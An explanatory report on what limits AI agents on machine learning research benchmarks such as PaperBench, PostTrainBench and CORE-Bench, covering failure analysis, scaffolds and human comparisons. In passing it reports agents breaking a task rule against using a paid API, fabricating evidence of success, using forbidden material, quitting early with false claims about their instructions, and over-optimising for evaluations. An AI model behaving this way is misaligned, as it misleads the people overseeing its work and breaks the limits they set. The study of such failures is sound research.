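# What AI agents' failures on machine learning research tasks show about what holds them back

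## What do these tests ask of an agent, and what makes one weakness the binding constraint?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, running code and using tools toward a goal without a person directing each step. Since 2024 researchers have tested such agents on the work of machine learning researchers: speeding up training code, improving existing models, repeating published studies and, most recently, answering research questions that have no published answer. Agents now complete a good deal of this work but still fail at much of it. Researchers disagree about the main reason they fail. Agents may lose track of long tasks, have poor ideas, debug badly or misjudge their own results.

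A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into actions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the scaffold shows the model the task and the history so far, runs any command in the model's reply, adds the output to the history and repeats. When the history grows too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold compresses it.

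The choice of scaffold can greatly change a result. On Rank and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold but 7.7% in an open-source one, barely above the 7.5% that the starting models score without training. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both Anthropic's scaffold and the open-source one. So a weakness that appears in an agent's log may come from the scaffold as much as from the model.

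Most of the tests concern research engineering, the practical work of writing, running, debugging and optimising machine learning experiments. Research also involves choosing what to investigate and deciding what the results mean, but these are harder to test.

### One task, from the brief to the submitted model

Rank and colleagues print a condensed log of one run, in which the agent, Claude Opus 4.5, had to get the highest possible score from a small model on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The model was Google's Gemma-3-4B, a "base" model that had learned to continue text but had no training as an assistant. The agent had ten hours, one H100 graphics processor and access to the web.

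The agent wrote a to-do list, checked the clock and tested the base model on 20 problems, where it scored 0%. It then searched for a dataset of coding exercises and wrote a training script that filtered out exercises resembling HumanEval problems, because the rules forbid training on the test. The first training run used 203,178 examples and stopped at a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and this run finished.

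The evaluation then crashed because a configuration file was missing. The agent found the cause, downloaded the file and measured 28.7% on 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, it trained again on up to 30,000 examples, reached 37.3% and copied the model into the submission folder. The whole run took 104 turns and cost $4.62 in model fees.

### Four families of test

In one type of test, the agent has to optimise a score. MLE-bench, for example, gives agents 75 contests from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and compares their results with the human leaderboards.

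Replication tests start from a finished study. CORE-Bench gives the agent the code and data from published computational work and checks whether it can reproduce the results, while PaperBench requires it to replicate a whole paper.

In post-training tests, an agent has to turn a base model into a useful one by training it further, as Opus 4.5 did in the run above. PostTrainBench pairs four base models with seven benchmarks. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, while the versions post-trained by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports newer results for one of those base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5% and the developer's version averaged 44.8%. This gap is smaller, but the two comparisons cover different sets of models, so they don't show exactly how fast it closed. The developers were also building general assistants,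 whereas the agent trains for one benchmark at a time.

Optimising a score, replicating a paper and post-training a model are verifiable tasks, meaning an automatic score can measure success. In open-ended research, the researcher must decide what to test, what counts as evidence and when a question is answered, and experts have to judge the outcome because there is no such score. For instance, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the answers.

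### Four weaknesses, and how to tell them apart

An agent's log records its commands, their output and usually some of its reasoning. Each of the four candidate weaknesses shows up differently in the log.

An agent loses coherence when it correctly states a rule, decision or finding in its log and later drops or contradicts it. In one PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after about two and a half hours that the rules forbade generating training data through OpenAI's paid interface. Around the seventh hour, after several failed training runs, it used the interface to generate training data anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could read.

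A failure comes from weak ideas when the code works, the experiments finish and the agent reports them accurately, but the plan could never have reached the goal. Weak ideas are also the cause when the agent's first plan fails and it has no better one.

An agent debugs poorly when a fault in the code or its environment makes a script crash or do something other than what the agent intended, and the agent fails to find the cause or fixes something else. The missing configuration file in the Opus 4.5 run would have counted as a debugging failure if the agent had not traced it.

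Once an experiment has been debugged and has produced output, an agent can still misjudge the result by drawing a conclusion that the output does not support. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 75 requests taken from real research projects and found a case of this. GLM-5.3-Flash had to explain why a network-security model generalised poorly. One of its checks detected no difference between datasets, and the agent put this down to a single cause that it had not tested.

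Failures do not always fit a single category. The training run that timed out at 38% could count as a weak plan, since it did not fit into ten hours, or as a misjudged result, if the agent had already seen how slowly training was going. *EXP-Bench* (2025) instead sorts failures by the stage of the work (design, implementation, execution and conclusion). Knowing the stage is not enough to identify the cause, though. An agent can write a faulty script because it cannot program the method or because it has forgotten an instruction.

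*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by cause. It examines 1,184 failed runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and identifies the error that decided the outcome of each run. In 57.9% of runs, the agent had the information it needed, or could have checked it, but ignored, forgot or misread it. In 32.8%, it lacked the knowledge or skill. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption. Such an assumption can lead to a bad plan, a wrong repair or a false conclusion, so these causes don't match the four weaknesses one to one either. Even people who have read the same logs may disagree about the cause. Kirgis and colleagues report that they could not agree on whether the failures they saw came from a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to stick with an early view.

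### The binding constraint

The binding constraint is the weakness whose repair alone would raise an agent's results the most. An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose a research project succeeds only if four things happen, and that each has its own probability once the earlier ones have happened:

- the agent has a good idea (0.6)
- the code works (0.9)
- the experiment runs to completion (0.9)
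- the agent reads the result soundly (0.3)

The chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 14.6%. Changing one figure at a time gives the following.

| Change | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
| Perfect code (0.9 to 1) | 16.2% |
| Perfect ideas (0.6 to 1) | 24.3% |
| Sound readings twice as often (0.3 to 0.6) | 29.2% |
| Perfect readings (0.3 to 1) | 48.6% |

Raising a stage's chance of success from *p* to 1 multiplies the overall chance of success by 1/*p*. That factor is at most 1.11 for code and is 3.33 for reading results. Reading results is therefore the binding constraint here, and even partly improving it would help more than perfecting the ideas.

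The binding constraint can change as the agent improves, and it also depends on the task. Once the agent interprets every result correctly, its lowest remaining figure is the 0.6 for ideas, so ideas become the constraint. If the same agent worked on a problem where an automatic score settled what each result meant, the figure for interpretation would be close to 1 from the start, and ideas would already be the constraint. The same agent can therefore have different binding constraints on tests with and without such a score.

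The definition leaves out cost. A laboratory with a cheap fix for its agent's code would reasonably take the extra 1.6 percentage points first.

### Why a count of failures can mislead

Counting the causes of failure in the logs of failed runs can misidentify the binding constraint, as it does with the invented numbers above. Of 1,000 projects, 400 fail for lack of a good idea. Of the other 600, 60 fail in the code and 54 in the run, which leaves 486. The agent misreads the result in 340 of those, and 146 succeed. Lack of a good idea is the most common cause of failure, but having a good idea every time would add only 97 successes, while doubling the rate at which the agent reads results correctly would add 146.

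The count is misleading because an early failure hides later ones. The 400 projects with bad ideas never produced a result worth reading. If they had started with good ideas, most of those that reached a result would have failed at that stage instead.

Real failures tend to start early. Among the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the median length was 27 steps and the median decisive error came at step 7. Visible signs of trouble typically appeared about ten steps after the error, so a reader who starts from the first error message will often blame the wrong step. The study used 2025 models on general computer tasks, so the exact figures may not carry over to machine learning research, but the masking would occur in any work done in stages.

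One failure can also cause others. In 26% of the failed runs the agent fabricated evidence of success, but 84% of these fabrications began only at or after the point from which the run never recovered. Stopping them would make the agent's reports more trustworthy but would rescue few of the runs. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated customer service for a bank, where an agent's first wrong action led on average to 3.2 further failed checks, so a tally of errors would count that one mistake about four times.

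Frequent errors may also be harmless. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) annotated 2,790 runs in which agents searched for information and wrote up an answer. The most common error was a gap in the evidence, but runs with this error failed less often than runs with some rarer errors, such as a missed check. Of the successful runs, 36.9% contained errors.

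Failure counts are also hard to compare between models when the models fail on different tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Cases of repeating a failed action fell from 12 to 2, while cases of giving up too early rose from 8 to 16. This rise doesn't show that o1 gave up more readily, because o1 had solved many of the easier tasks and its remaining failures came from harder ones.

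The worked example multiplies its four figures, which is only safe if success at one stage does not depend on how well the others went. Results from Lin and colleagues suggest that it often does. They marked each piece of work against a checklist averaging 15.6 items. The strongest model, GPT-6.1-Sol, passed 92.7% of items. If the items were independent, it would pass the whole list on roughly 31% of tasks (0.927 to the power of 15.6), but it did so on 66.2%. Its failures cluster in a minority of tasks, perhaps because one mistake leads to others, or because some tasks are much harder than the rest. In research the links between stages could be strong, because an agent that misreads a pilot experiment will probably choose a worse idea for the next one. Improving its judgment would then improve its ideas as well, and this could not be predicted from a count of failures.

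Some methods come closer to identifying causes. *AgentRx* (2026) has annotators mark every failure in a log and then pick the critical one, the earliest from which the agent does not recover. This keeps them from counting consequences as separate causes, but later weaknesses stay hidden. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes a single step, reruns everything after it and checks whether the run now succeeds. This is much closer to the definition of a binding constraint because it measures the effect of a repair.

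### Why the answer matters for forecasts

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that agents will soon carry out AI research themselves, and one common argument rests on extrapolating the length of the tasks they can finish. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at the evaluation organisation METR, measure this length with the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. They found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. If that trend continues, it will reach a month of human work between mid-2028 and mid-2031. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

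Every task behind the original trend had an automatic score. If lost coherence or poor debugging holds agents back, longer horizons are a sign that the obstacle is shrinking, and research ability should grow with them. If agents are instead held back by misjudging results on questions without a score, they could reach a horizon of a month and still need people to decide what their experiments mean. Kirgis and colleagues point out that AI research might speed up considerably even if agents can't do open-ended work, because nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on that work.

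## Do human experts overtake agents when both get more time?

Given more time, human experts have so far overtaken agents where researchers have measured both. In a July 2026 note on how well agents optimise code, METR says that agents generally outperform people on small budgets and fall behind on large ones. A budget here is the limit on time, computing or money for one task. METR cites two benchmarks that scored agents and human experts at several budgets, RE-Bench (2024) and PaperBench (2025). In both, the experts scored lower than the agents at the smallest budgets but overtook them at larger ones.

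An agent that leads early and then stops improving can evidently do the early work. It may stop improving because of any of the four weaknesses, or because the test limits its time, the number of commands it can run or the amount of text the model can read.

RE-Bench's tasks are more self-contained than PaperBench's. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes RE-Bench as seven research engineering problems, most of which have a scoring function that measures the agent's progress. PaperBench has no such function, and each of its tasks would take a human expert at least several days.

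### How PaperBench scores a replication

PaperBench consists of 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) selected as Spotlight or Oral papers. The agent receives a paper and clarifications from its authors, and has to write all the code from scratch. It may search the web but not open the authors' code. Agents used forbidden material in 10 of 646 runs, and the PaperBench team set those scores to zero.

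The agent must also hand in a script that repeats the whole replication. After the agent finishes, the evaluators copy the submission to a new machine and run the script there, which lets them tell regenerated results from numbers the agent typed in.

For each paper, the team and one of the original authors wrote a rubric, which the agent never sees. The rubric divides the replication into a tree of smaller and smaller requirements. Across the 20 papers, the branches end in 8,316 requirements, and a submission either passes or fails each one. Every requirement has a weight, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores beneath it. If a branch holds two requirements with weights of 3 and 1, and the submission passes only the heavier one, the branch scores 75%. Repeating this calculation up to the root gives the final score.

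The requirements come in three types:

- **Code development:** the source code contains a correct implementation of some part of the paper.
- **Execution:** the script actually ran that part successfully.
- **Result match:** the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

Grading one submission by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues gave the job to a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. They checked its grades against human grades on five partial replications. The model's F1 score, which falls when it passes bad work or fails good work, was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. It was better at checking results (0.94) than code (0.72). Agents earn most of their points for code, so most of their score comes from the grades that are least certain.

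### Where the curves cross

For the human comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers. They had the same materials as the agents and in most cases the same graphics processor, and they could use assistants such as ChatGPT. They worked part-time for up to four weeks, and after the first week only the best of the three attempts on each paper continued. Their recorded hours include time when experiments ran unattended.

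The agent was o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, which worked for 36 hours in a scaffold that did not let it stop early. The team graded its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. o1 led at first while the human scores rose slowly, perhaps because people were still reading the paper. Its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and the people overtook it after 24 hours. On the three papers that people worked on for 48 hours, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

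The gap is probably smaller than those two figures suggest. The o1 curve averages three runs, whereas the human figure takes the best of three attempts, which would be higher even if the two groups were equally able. Three papers is also a very small sample. Selection explains the different shapes of the curves less well, because choosing the best attempt after a week does not make that attempt keep improving for the rest of the month.

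An hour of a model's time also costs much less than an hour of an expert's, which is one reason METR prefers to compare spending. A 12-hour run of o1 on one paper cost about $400 in model fees, or $33 an hour. Starace and colleagues value an expert's time at $100 an hour when they estimate the cost of grading. At that rate, people overtook o1 after about $2,400 of work, and a 48-hour attempt cost $4,800. So o1 would have been the better choice for someone with $400 to spend on a replication, but not for someone with $5,000. METR calls the budget at which the two perform equally well the expenditure horizon.

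### Agents that stopped before their time was up

In the main PaperBench experiment, agents had up to 12 hours but could end the run early. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 21.0% across the 20 papers, o1 averaged 13.2%, and the four other models scored below 10%. The logs showed that all the models except Claude often stopped early, claiming either that they had finished or that they had hit a problem they could not solve. They usually justified stopping by claiming that their instructions asked for only a partial replication.

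Starace and colleagues then built a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which removed the option to stop and prompted the model at every turn to take only the next step. They tested three models in it.

| Model, 12-hour limit | Free to stop | Unable to stop |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

Stopping early clearly hurt o1's score, which nearly doubled with the new scaffold. But the scaffold changed the instructions as well as removing the option to stop, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Claude's lower score suggests that the instructions mattered. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new instructions suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have beaten o1 if they had removed only the option to stop.

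Extra hours explain little of o1's gain. On the papers used for the human comparison, its score barely changed after the first hour, so most of the improvement must have come from work it did early on, around when it would previously have quit. Tripling the limit to 36 hours raised its average over all 20 papers from 24.4% to only 26.0%. Early stopping may have been the main limit on o1 at first, but once the scaffold prevented it, something other than time held the agent back.

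Newer models no longer gain much from being prevented from stopping. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both scaffolds on all 20 papers with a 24-hour limit. When the agent could not stop, Gemini-3-Flash's average score rose from 19.3% to 20.6%, while GLM-5's fell from 22.6% to 22.4%. The cost per paper rose from $6.25 to $27.44 for Gemini and from $4.90 to $54.90 for GLM-5. Scores on single papers changed much more than the averages. Gemini's fell from 24.5% to 3.1% on a paper about shrinking language models and rose from 20.9% to 45.1% on one about statistical inference. These swings could be chance, since scores for the same agent and paper often vary widely between runs.

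### Most of the points are for code

The scores by type of requirement show that o1 reproduced almost none of the papers' findings, even though its overall score was 26%.

| | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, free to stop, 12 hours | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, unable to stop, 12 hours | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, unable to stop, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
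| Best of three people, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Starace and colleagues conclude that these models could write a lot of code but could not integrate, test and run it well enough to get results. The agents' submitted scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average, although the evaluators allowed 12 hours. That is little time for the training runs that most of these papers depend on.

The human advantage over the 36-hour o1 agent grows from code, where people scored 1.7 times as much, to execution (2.8 times) and results (about six times). These ratios are rough, because the human figures cover three papers and the agents' figures cover all 20. Even the best human attempts matched less than a tenth of the results by weight, so nobody in the study came close to replicating a whole paper.

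The extra 24 hours did not improve o1's code. Its scores for execution and results rose slightly, perhaps because it spent the time running code it had already written, but the gain in execution is small enough to be noise.

The low scores for results do not show that the agents misread their experiments, since a script that fails leaves no result to misread.

A cheaper version of the test, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the code requirements and never runs the submission. It doesn't need expensive graphics processors, and grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66. On this version o1 scored 43.4%. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the judge's rating of the code accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. A high score on Code-Dev is therefore weak evidence that an agent can replicate research.

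Agents show a similar gap between understanding and results in physics. *PRBench* (2026) tests agents on 30 tasks that involve reproducing computed results from published physics papers. Several agents did moderately well at following instructions and understanding the methods, but they consistently failed to reproduce the data accurately. The best system scored 34% overall, and no agent completed a single task end to end. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers several sciences, scores only the output of a program that the evaluators can rerun, not the agent's own account of what it found.

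### What the 2026 scores add

The scores of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now out of date. In the 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 averaged 29.5% on the full set of papers in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. Chen and colleagues' own system, AiScientist, reached 30.5% with Gemini-3-Flash and 33.7% with GLM-5.

AiScientist has a coordinating agent that hands work to specialists for reading the paper, planning, programming and running experiments. The specialists record their plans, logs, failures and results in shared files that agents can consult at later stages. With GLM-5, the system scored 11 points more than the better of the two simple scaffolds and cost $12.20 per paper, less than a quarter of what GLM-5 cost when it was unable to stop. Removing the shared files lowered the system's score by 6.4 points. Extra time seems to help an agent more when it can build on a record of its earlier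 work.

It is hard to tell how much agents have improved since 2025. Chen and colleagues gave each run 24 hours on a different graphics processor and judged the results with GPT-5.4, which may be stricter or more lenient than o3-mini. Scores that developers publish may not be comparable either. OpenAI's December 2025 system card (safety report) for GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, reports results on a version with only ten papers.

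Chen and colleagues did not test people again either. The human score of 41.4% comes from three papers and the 33.7% from 20, so PaperBench can't show whether experts would still overtake the best agents of 2026, or after how many hours. The most recent evidence that they would comes from a different task, speeding up the training of a small language model. METR estimated that the budget above which people became the better investment was $3,000 or less, even against the strongest models it tried.

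### When the test itself flattens the curve

An agent's score can stop rising because the agent can't improve its work any further or because the test prevents it from doing so. Suppose a test allows 12 hours but limits the agent to 200 commands, and the agent uses them all in two hours. Its score will stay flat for the remaining ten hours, even if more commands would have let it improve. A time limit on each command has a similar effect if it cuts off every long training run, and so does a scaffold that discards the notes an agent needs to continue.

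In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied how much such limits matter. Their main experiment gave six models far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The scaffold summarized long histories (context compaction), and the models could submit up to 999 answers per run. The gains below are averages across the models.

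| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Extended budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

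On the first two benchmarks, the models could do a good deal more than they showed under the usual budget, although the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems. Scores on Terminal-Bench barely rose, but its budget grew by only 37%. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. That estimate is very uncertain, but McFadyen and colleagues also found that all six models were still improving at the maximum budget. They measured the gain between half the maximum budget and all of it, converted it into points per tenfold increase, and treated a curve as flat if the result was below one point.

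How runs end helps to separate the two kinds of plateau. McFadyen and colleagues had another model stop a run once three answers in a row were essentially the same. When the agents got no feedback on their answers, 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended this way and 8% used up their tokens. More tokens would have done little for agents that were repeating themselves. On Terminal-Bench, 34% of runs used up their tokens, so the budget limited many of them.

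Even a real plateau can have different causes. In a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much newer Mythos Preview stopped improving before the limit. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the end of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

o1 had 36 hours on PaperBench but made most of its progress in one, so lack of time did not limit it. Starace and colleagues attribute the plateau to o1's inability to plan how to improve its submission. But o1 may equally have lost track of what it had already tried, and their experiment cannot rule this out. The basic PaperBench scaffold, from which the team developed IterativeAgent, deleted older messages when the history approached the limit of what the model could read. Chen and colleagues' gain from shared files makes the explanation that o1 lost track more plausible. On a smaller version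 of MLE-bench, too, their system started more slowly than Codex but kept improving after Codex had levelled off.

McFadyen and colleagues did not use any benchmark of machine learning research, so their figures cannot show how much higher o1 might have scored. But their FrontierMath results give a reason to expect newer agents' curves to look different. The two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. A test with a fixed, modest budget would therefore underrate the newer models most.

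More computing does not always help, however. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes a version of PostTrainBench shortened from ten hours per task to five. When models put more effort into reasoning, they sometimes optimised too narrowly for the evaluation, which lowered their scores.

### One long run or many short ones

Ten hours of agent time can go into one ten-hour run or ten one-hour runs. A long run lets the agent build on its earlier work, but it may spend most of that time pursuing a bad decision. Short runs give it several fresh starts, but none can build on work from the others.

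McFadyen and colleagues compared these options using the same total number of tokens. They gave all the tokens to one run or divided them among ten, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. At the largest budgets, dividing the tokens raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, where an agent answers a question without using tools. The gain was much smaller on tasks where the agent works in a persistent software environment. Average scores rose from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench and from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro.

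On these longer tasks, ten short runs beat one long run only near the largest budget, at 5 to 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller budgets, each short run ended before it could make progress. Newer models also gained less from fresh starts. Three of them, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath when their tokens were divided among shorter runs, which suggests that they had become better at using a long run.

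Counting the best of ten runs assumes that someone can tell which one is best. For many software tasks, an automatic test of the code can do this. On PaperBench the agent never sees its score, so it would have to use its own judgement to choose between ten attempts. The human experts did not have to choose, because the evaluators graded their attempts after a week and picked the one to continue.

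Repeated runs also fail to help when they all find the same things. METR compares research to picking apples to explain why an agent that can achieve more than a person with $1,000 can't simply be run twice for twice the gain. An agent that can reach only the lower branches strips them quickly, leaving nothing for a second agent of the same height. A person picks more slowly but can reach higher branches.

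A hypothetical example shows how this makes the curves cross. Suppose a project offers 100 points, but the agent can reach only 25 of them. Each hour, the agent earns half of the points it can still reach, while a person earns one point.

| Hours | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 24.6 | 6 |
| 24 | 25.0 | 24 |
| 48 | 25.0 | 48 |

The person overtakes the agent just after the 25th hour. Doubling the agent's speed would barely change that, because the agent would only reach the same 25 points sooner. If the agent could reach 50 points, the person would need 50 hours to catch up.

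An agent that could reach every result human experts can might never fall behind them. METR expects that at some point experts will no longer overtake agents when both get more time, and that if this became true of all the work involved in developing frontier AI, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

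## Is writing and debugging code still the obstacle?

In 2025, agents often failed to turn an idea into working code even when researchers described it in detail. By 2026, the best agents could run nearly all the published code in the main tests of this skill, though these tests include only code that people have already got to work. Agents still make coding mistakes, but these now tend to produce a wrong number instead of an error message, and agents rarely notice them.

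PaperBench can't show how much of the difficulty comes from writing and debugging code, because its agents also had to plan a whole replication. In a cleaner test, the agent gets the idea and only has to carry it out.

### Nineteen speed records with the recipe supplied

The NanoGPT Speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model, the size of OpenAI's GPT-2, as quickly as possible. Entrants use eight H100 graphics processors, and the clock stops when the model's error on unseen text falls to a fixed level. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3 in 21 records. Each record comes with its training script and a summary of what changed.

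Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) turned these records into 19 tasks for *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*. In each task, the agent receives the script behind one record and has to match the next record, either without help or with hints that describe the improvement. A hint can be pseudocode (the change written out as program-like steps), a prose explanation or a short text in the style of a research paper. A language model drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

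The score is the share of the known speed-up that the agent recovers. If one record takes 10 minutes and the next takes 8, an agent that reaches 9 minutes scores 50%. The agent had 20 attempts in each run, and the researchers tried five ways of organising them, from 20 separate attempts to a search that kept building on the best script so far. The table gives the range of average scores across the five.

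| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Prose | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20% on average.

Weak ideas can't explain the agents' low scores with hints, because each hint described a change that a person had already used to set a record. Running time also showed whether the agent's version worked. The best agent still recovered less than half of the speed-up. o3-mini recovered at least 40% of the speed-up from pseudocode but at most 26% from prose about the same change, so it lost much of the gain in turning a description into a program. Some of that loss may come from details that the prose left out.

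Missing knowledge also did not seem to be the main trouble, at least in the one case the researchers tested. One record relied on FlexAttention, a software module that may have been too new to appear in the models' training data. When the researchers added its documentation to the hints, o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10% to 6%.

In the logs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's crashed scripts gradually came to outnumber its working ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro crashed less than the other models but still recovered little of the speed-up. Zhao, Magka and colleagues suggest that its code was more robust because it did not implement the faster methods correctly. Search methods that reserved some attempts for repairing crashed scripts did no better overall than those that didn't.

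Small failures also accumulated when an agent had to build on its own work. With all three hints, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the first speed-up. It recovered about 20% of the second when it continued from its own script and about 60% when it started from the human record. When it kept building on its own work, it recovered none of the third.

These results are for models from early 2025, and the live competition has continued since then. *Aster* (2026) reports that its AI system, also called Aster, cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mainly by refining low-level graphics processor code. Two other AI systems had already contributed speed-ups of 0.9% and 1.3%. So AI systems can now write working improvements to a script that people have spent well over a year optimising. But these gains are small, and they don't show how many of the 19 earlier steps the same systems could reproduce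 from a description.

### Right at one stage, wrong at another

*EXP-Bench* covers more of an experiment than the speedrun tasks do. Its 461 tasks come from 51 papers presented at two leading machine learning conferences in 2024. The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It has 40 minutes to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and answer the question. A language model grades the design, the code and the conclusion against the published versions, and the evaluators run the code to see whether it works.

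| Agent | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | Right at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18.4% | 20.3% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% | 35.0% | 33.2% | 13.4% | 0.4% |

The evaluators ran the code for only 420 of o3-mini's tasks and 235 of Claude's, so the last column represents about two complete experiments for o3-mini and one for Claude.

Scores fall this far partly because an experiment has to pass four checks at once. But the scoring exaggerates the drop, because the design and implementation scores give partial credit and the last column does not. An agent that meets a fifth of the design requirements on every task scores 20% for design without getting a single design fully right.

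Faulty code was only part of the problem. EXP-Bench applied its requirements one at a time and averaged the results across agents. The average score was 20.6% after a check for forbidden shortcuts and invented data. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, before the graders considered the code. Requiring a correct implementation lowered it to 0.4%, and requiring the code to run lowered it to 0.2%. Better code would probably have improved some conclusions, since an agent whose experiment never ran can only guess at the answer, but it would not have corrected the designs.

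Many of the coding failures were basic. In 39.7% of the implementation failures, the agent left out an essential part of the method, such as a technique for varying the training images. At the execution stage, 29.4% of failures came from a badly configured environment, such as one without PyTorch, a library that much machine learning code depends on. Another 23.8% came from errors in scripts and files, such as a model name that the library did not recognise.

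### Published code that already works

Agents have improved most at running other people's code. On the hardest level of CORE-Bench, the agent receives a study's code, data and README file but no instructions for setting up the software. It has to install the code's dependencies, run the code and answer questions about the output. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent scored 19% when CORE-Bench appeared in 2024 and that Claude Opus 4.1 later reached 51.1%.

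Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts to the answer in 20. They fixed or removed these tasks and added new ones, for a total of 39. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in one scaffold, and several OpenAI agents solved 38. The best agent also solved all 19 tasks in a second set, mostly from physics and engineering.

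The scaffold still made a large difference. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the 39 tasks in Codex but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold. It solved every task in at least one of the scaffolds, however.

Nadgir and colleagues also compared agents with people. Five members of the team, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce results from 20 papers. They did half the sessions without AI and half with GPT-5.4 in Codex. The sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long, and five of the 25 reached the three-hour limit. No session with the agent reached the limit, and the agent completed the task on its own in 19 of 25. It left 2 of the 114 obstacles it met unresolved, while people working alone left 11 of 60.

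The study's participants were among its authors, so they may have favoured the agent, and the study did not check whether the reproduced results were correct. The study is good evidence that agents can get unfamiliar code to run, but weaker evidence that they get correct results.

### How agents handle crashes

When code crashes, it usually prints an error message, which gives the agent somewhere to start. In one CORE-Bench task, a program used PyTorch to load its data through 16 helper processes, which communicate through special files called sockets. The program crashed because the operating system limits a socket's full file path to 108 bytes, and the test had put the program in a deeply nested folder, which made the path too long. In two different scaffolds, GPT-5.4 traced the crash to the path length, set the number of helper processes to zero and ran the program successfully.

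Other crashes come from running out of memory. *PRBench* found that agents working on physics simulations often built a dense matrix, which stores every entry, where the problem called for a sparse one, which stores only the nonzero entries. A dense matrix with 100,000 rows and 100,000 columns has 10 billion entries and takes up 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each. If only five entries in each row are nonzero, a sparse matrix stores 500,000 numbers, which take up 4 megabytes, plus a record of their positions. To avoid this crash, an agent has to consider the size of the problem as well as the formula.

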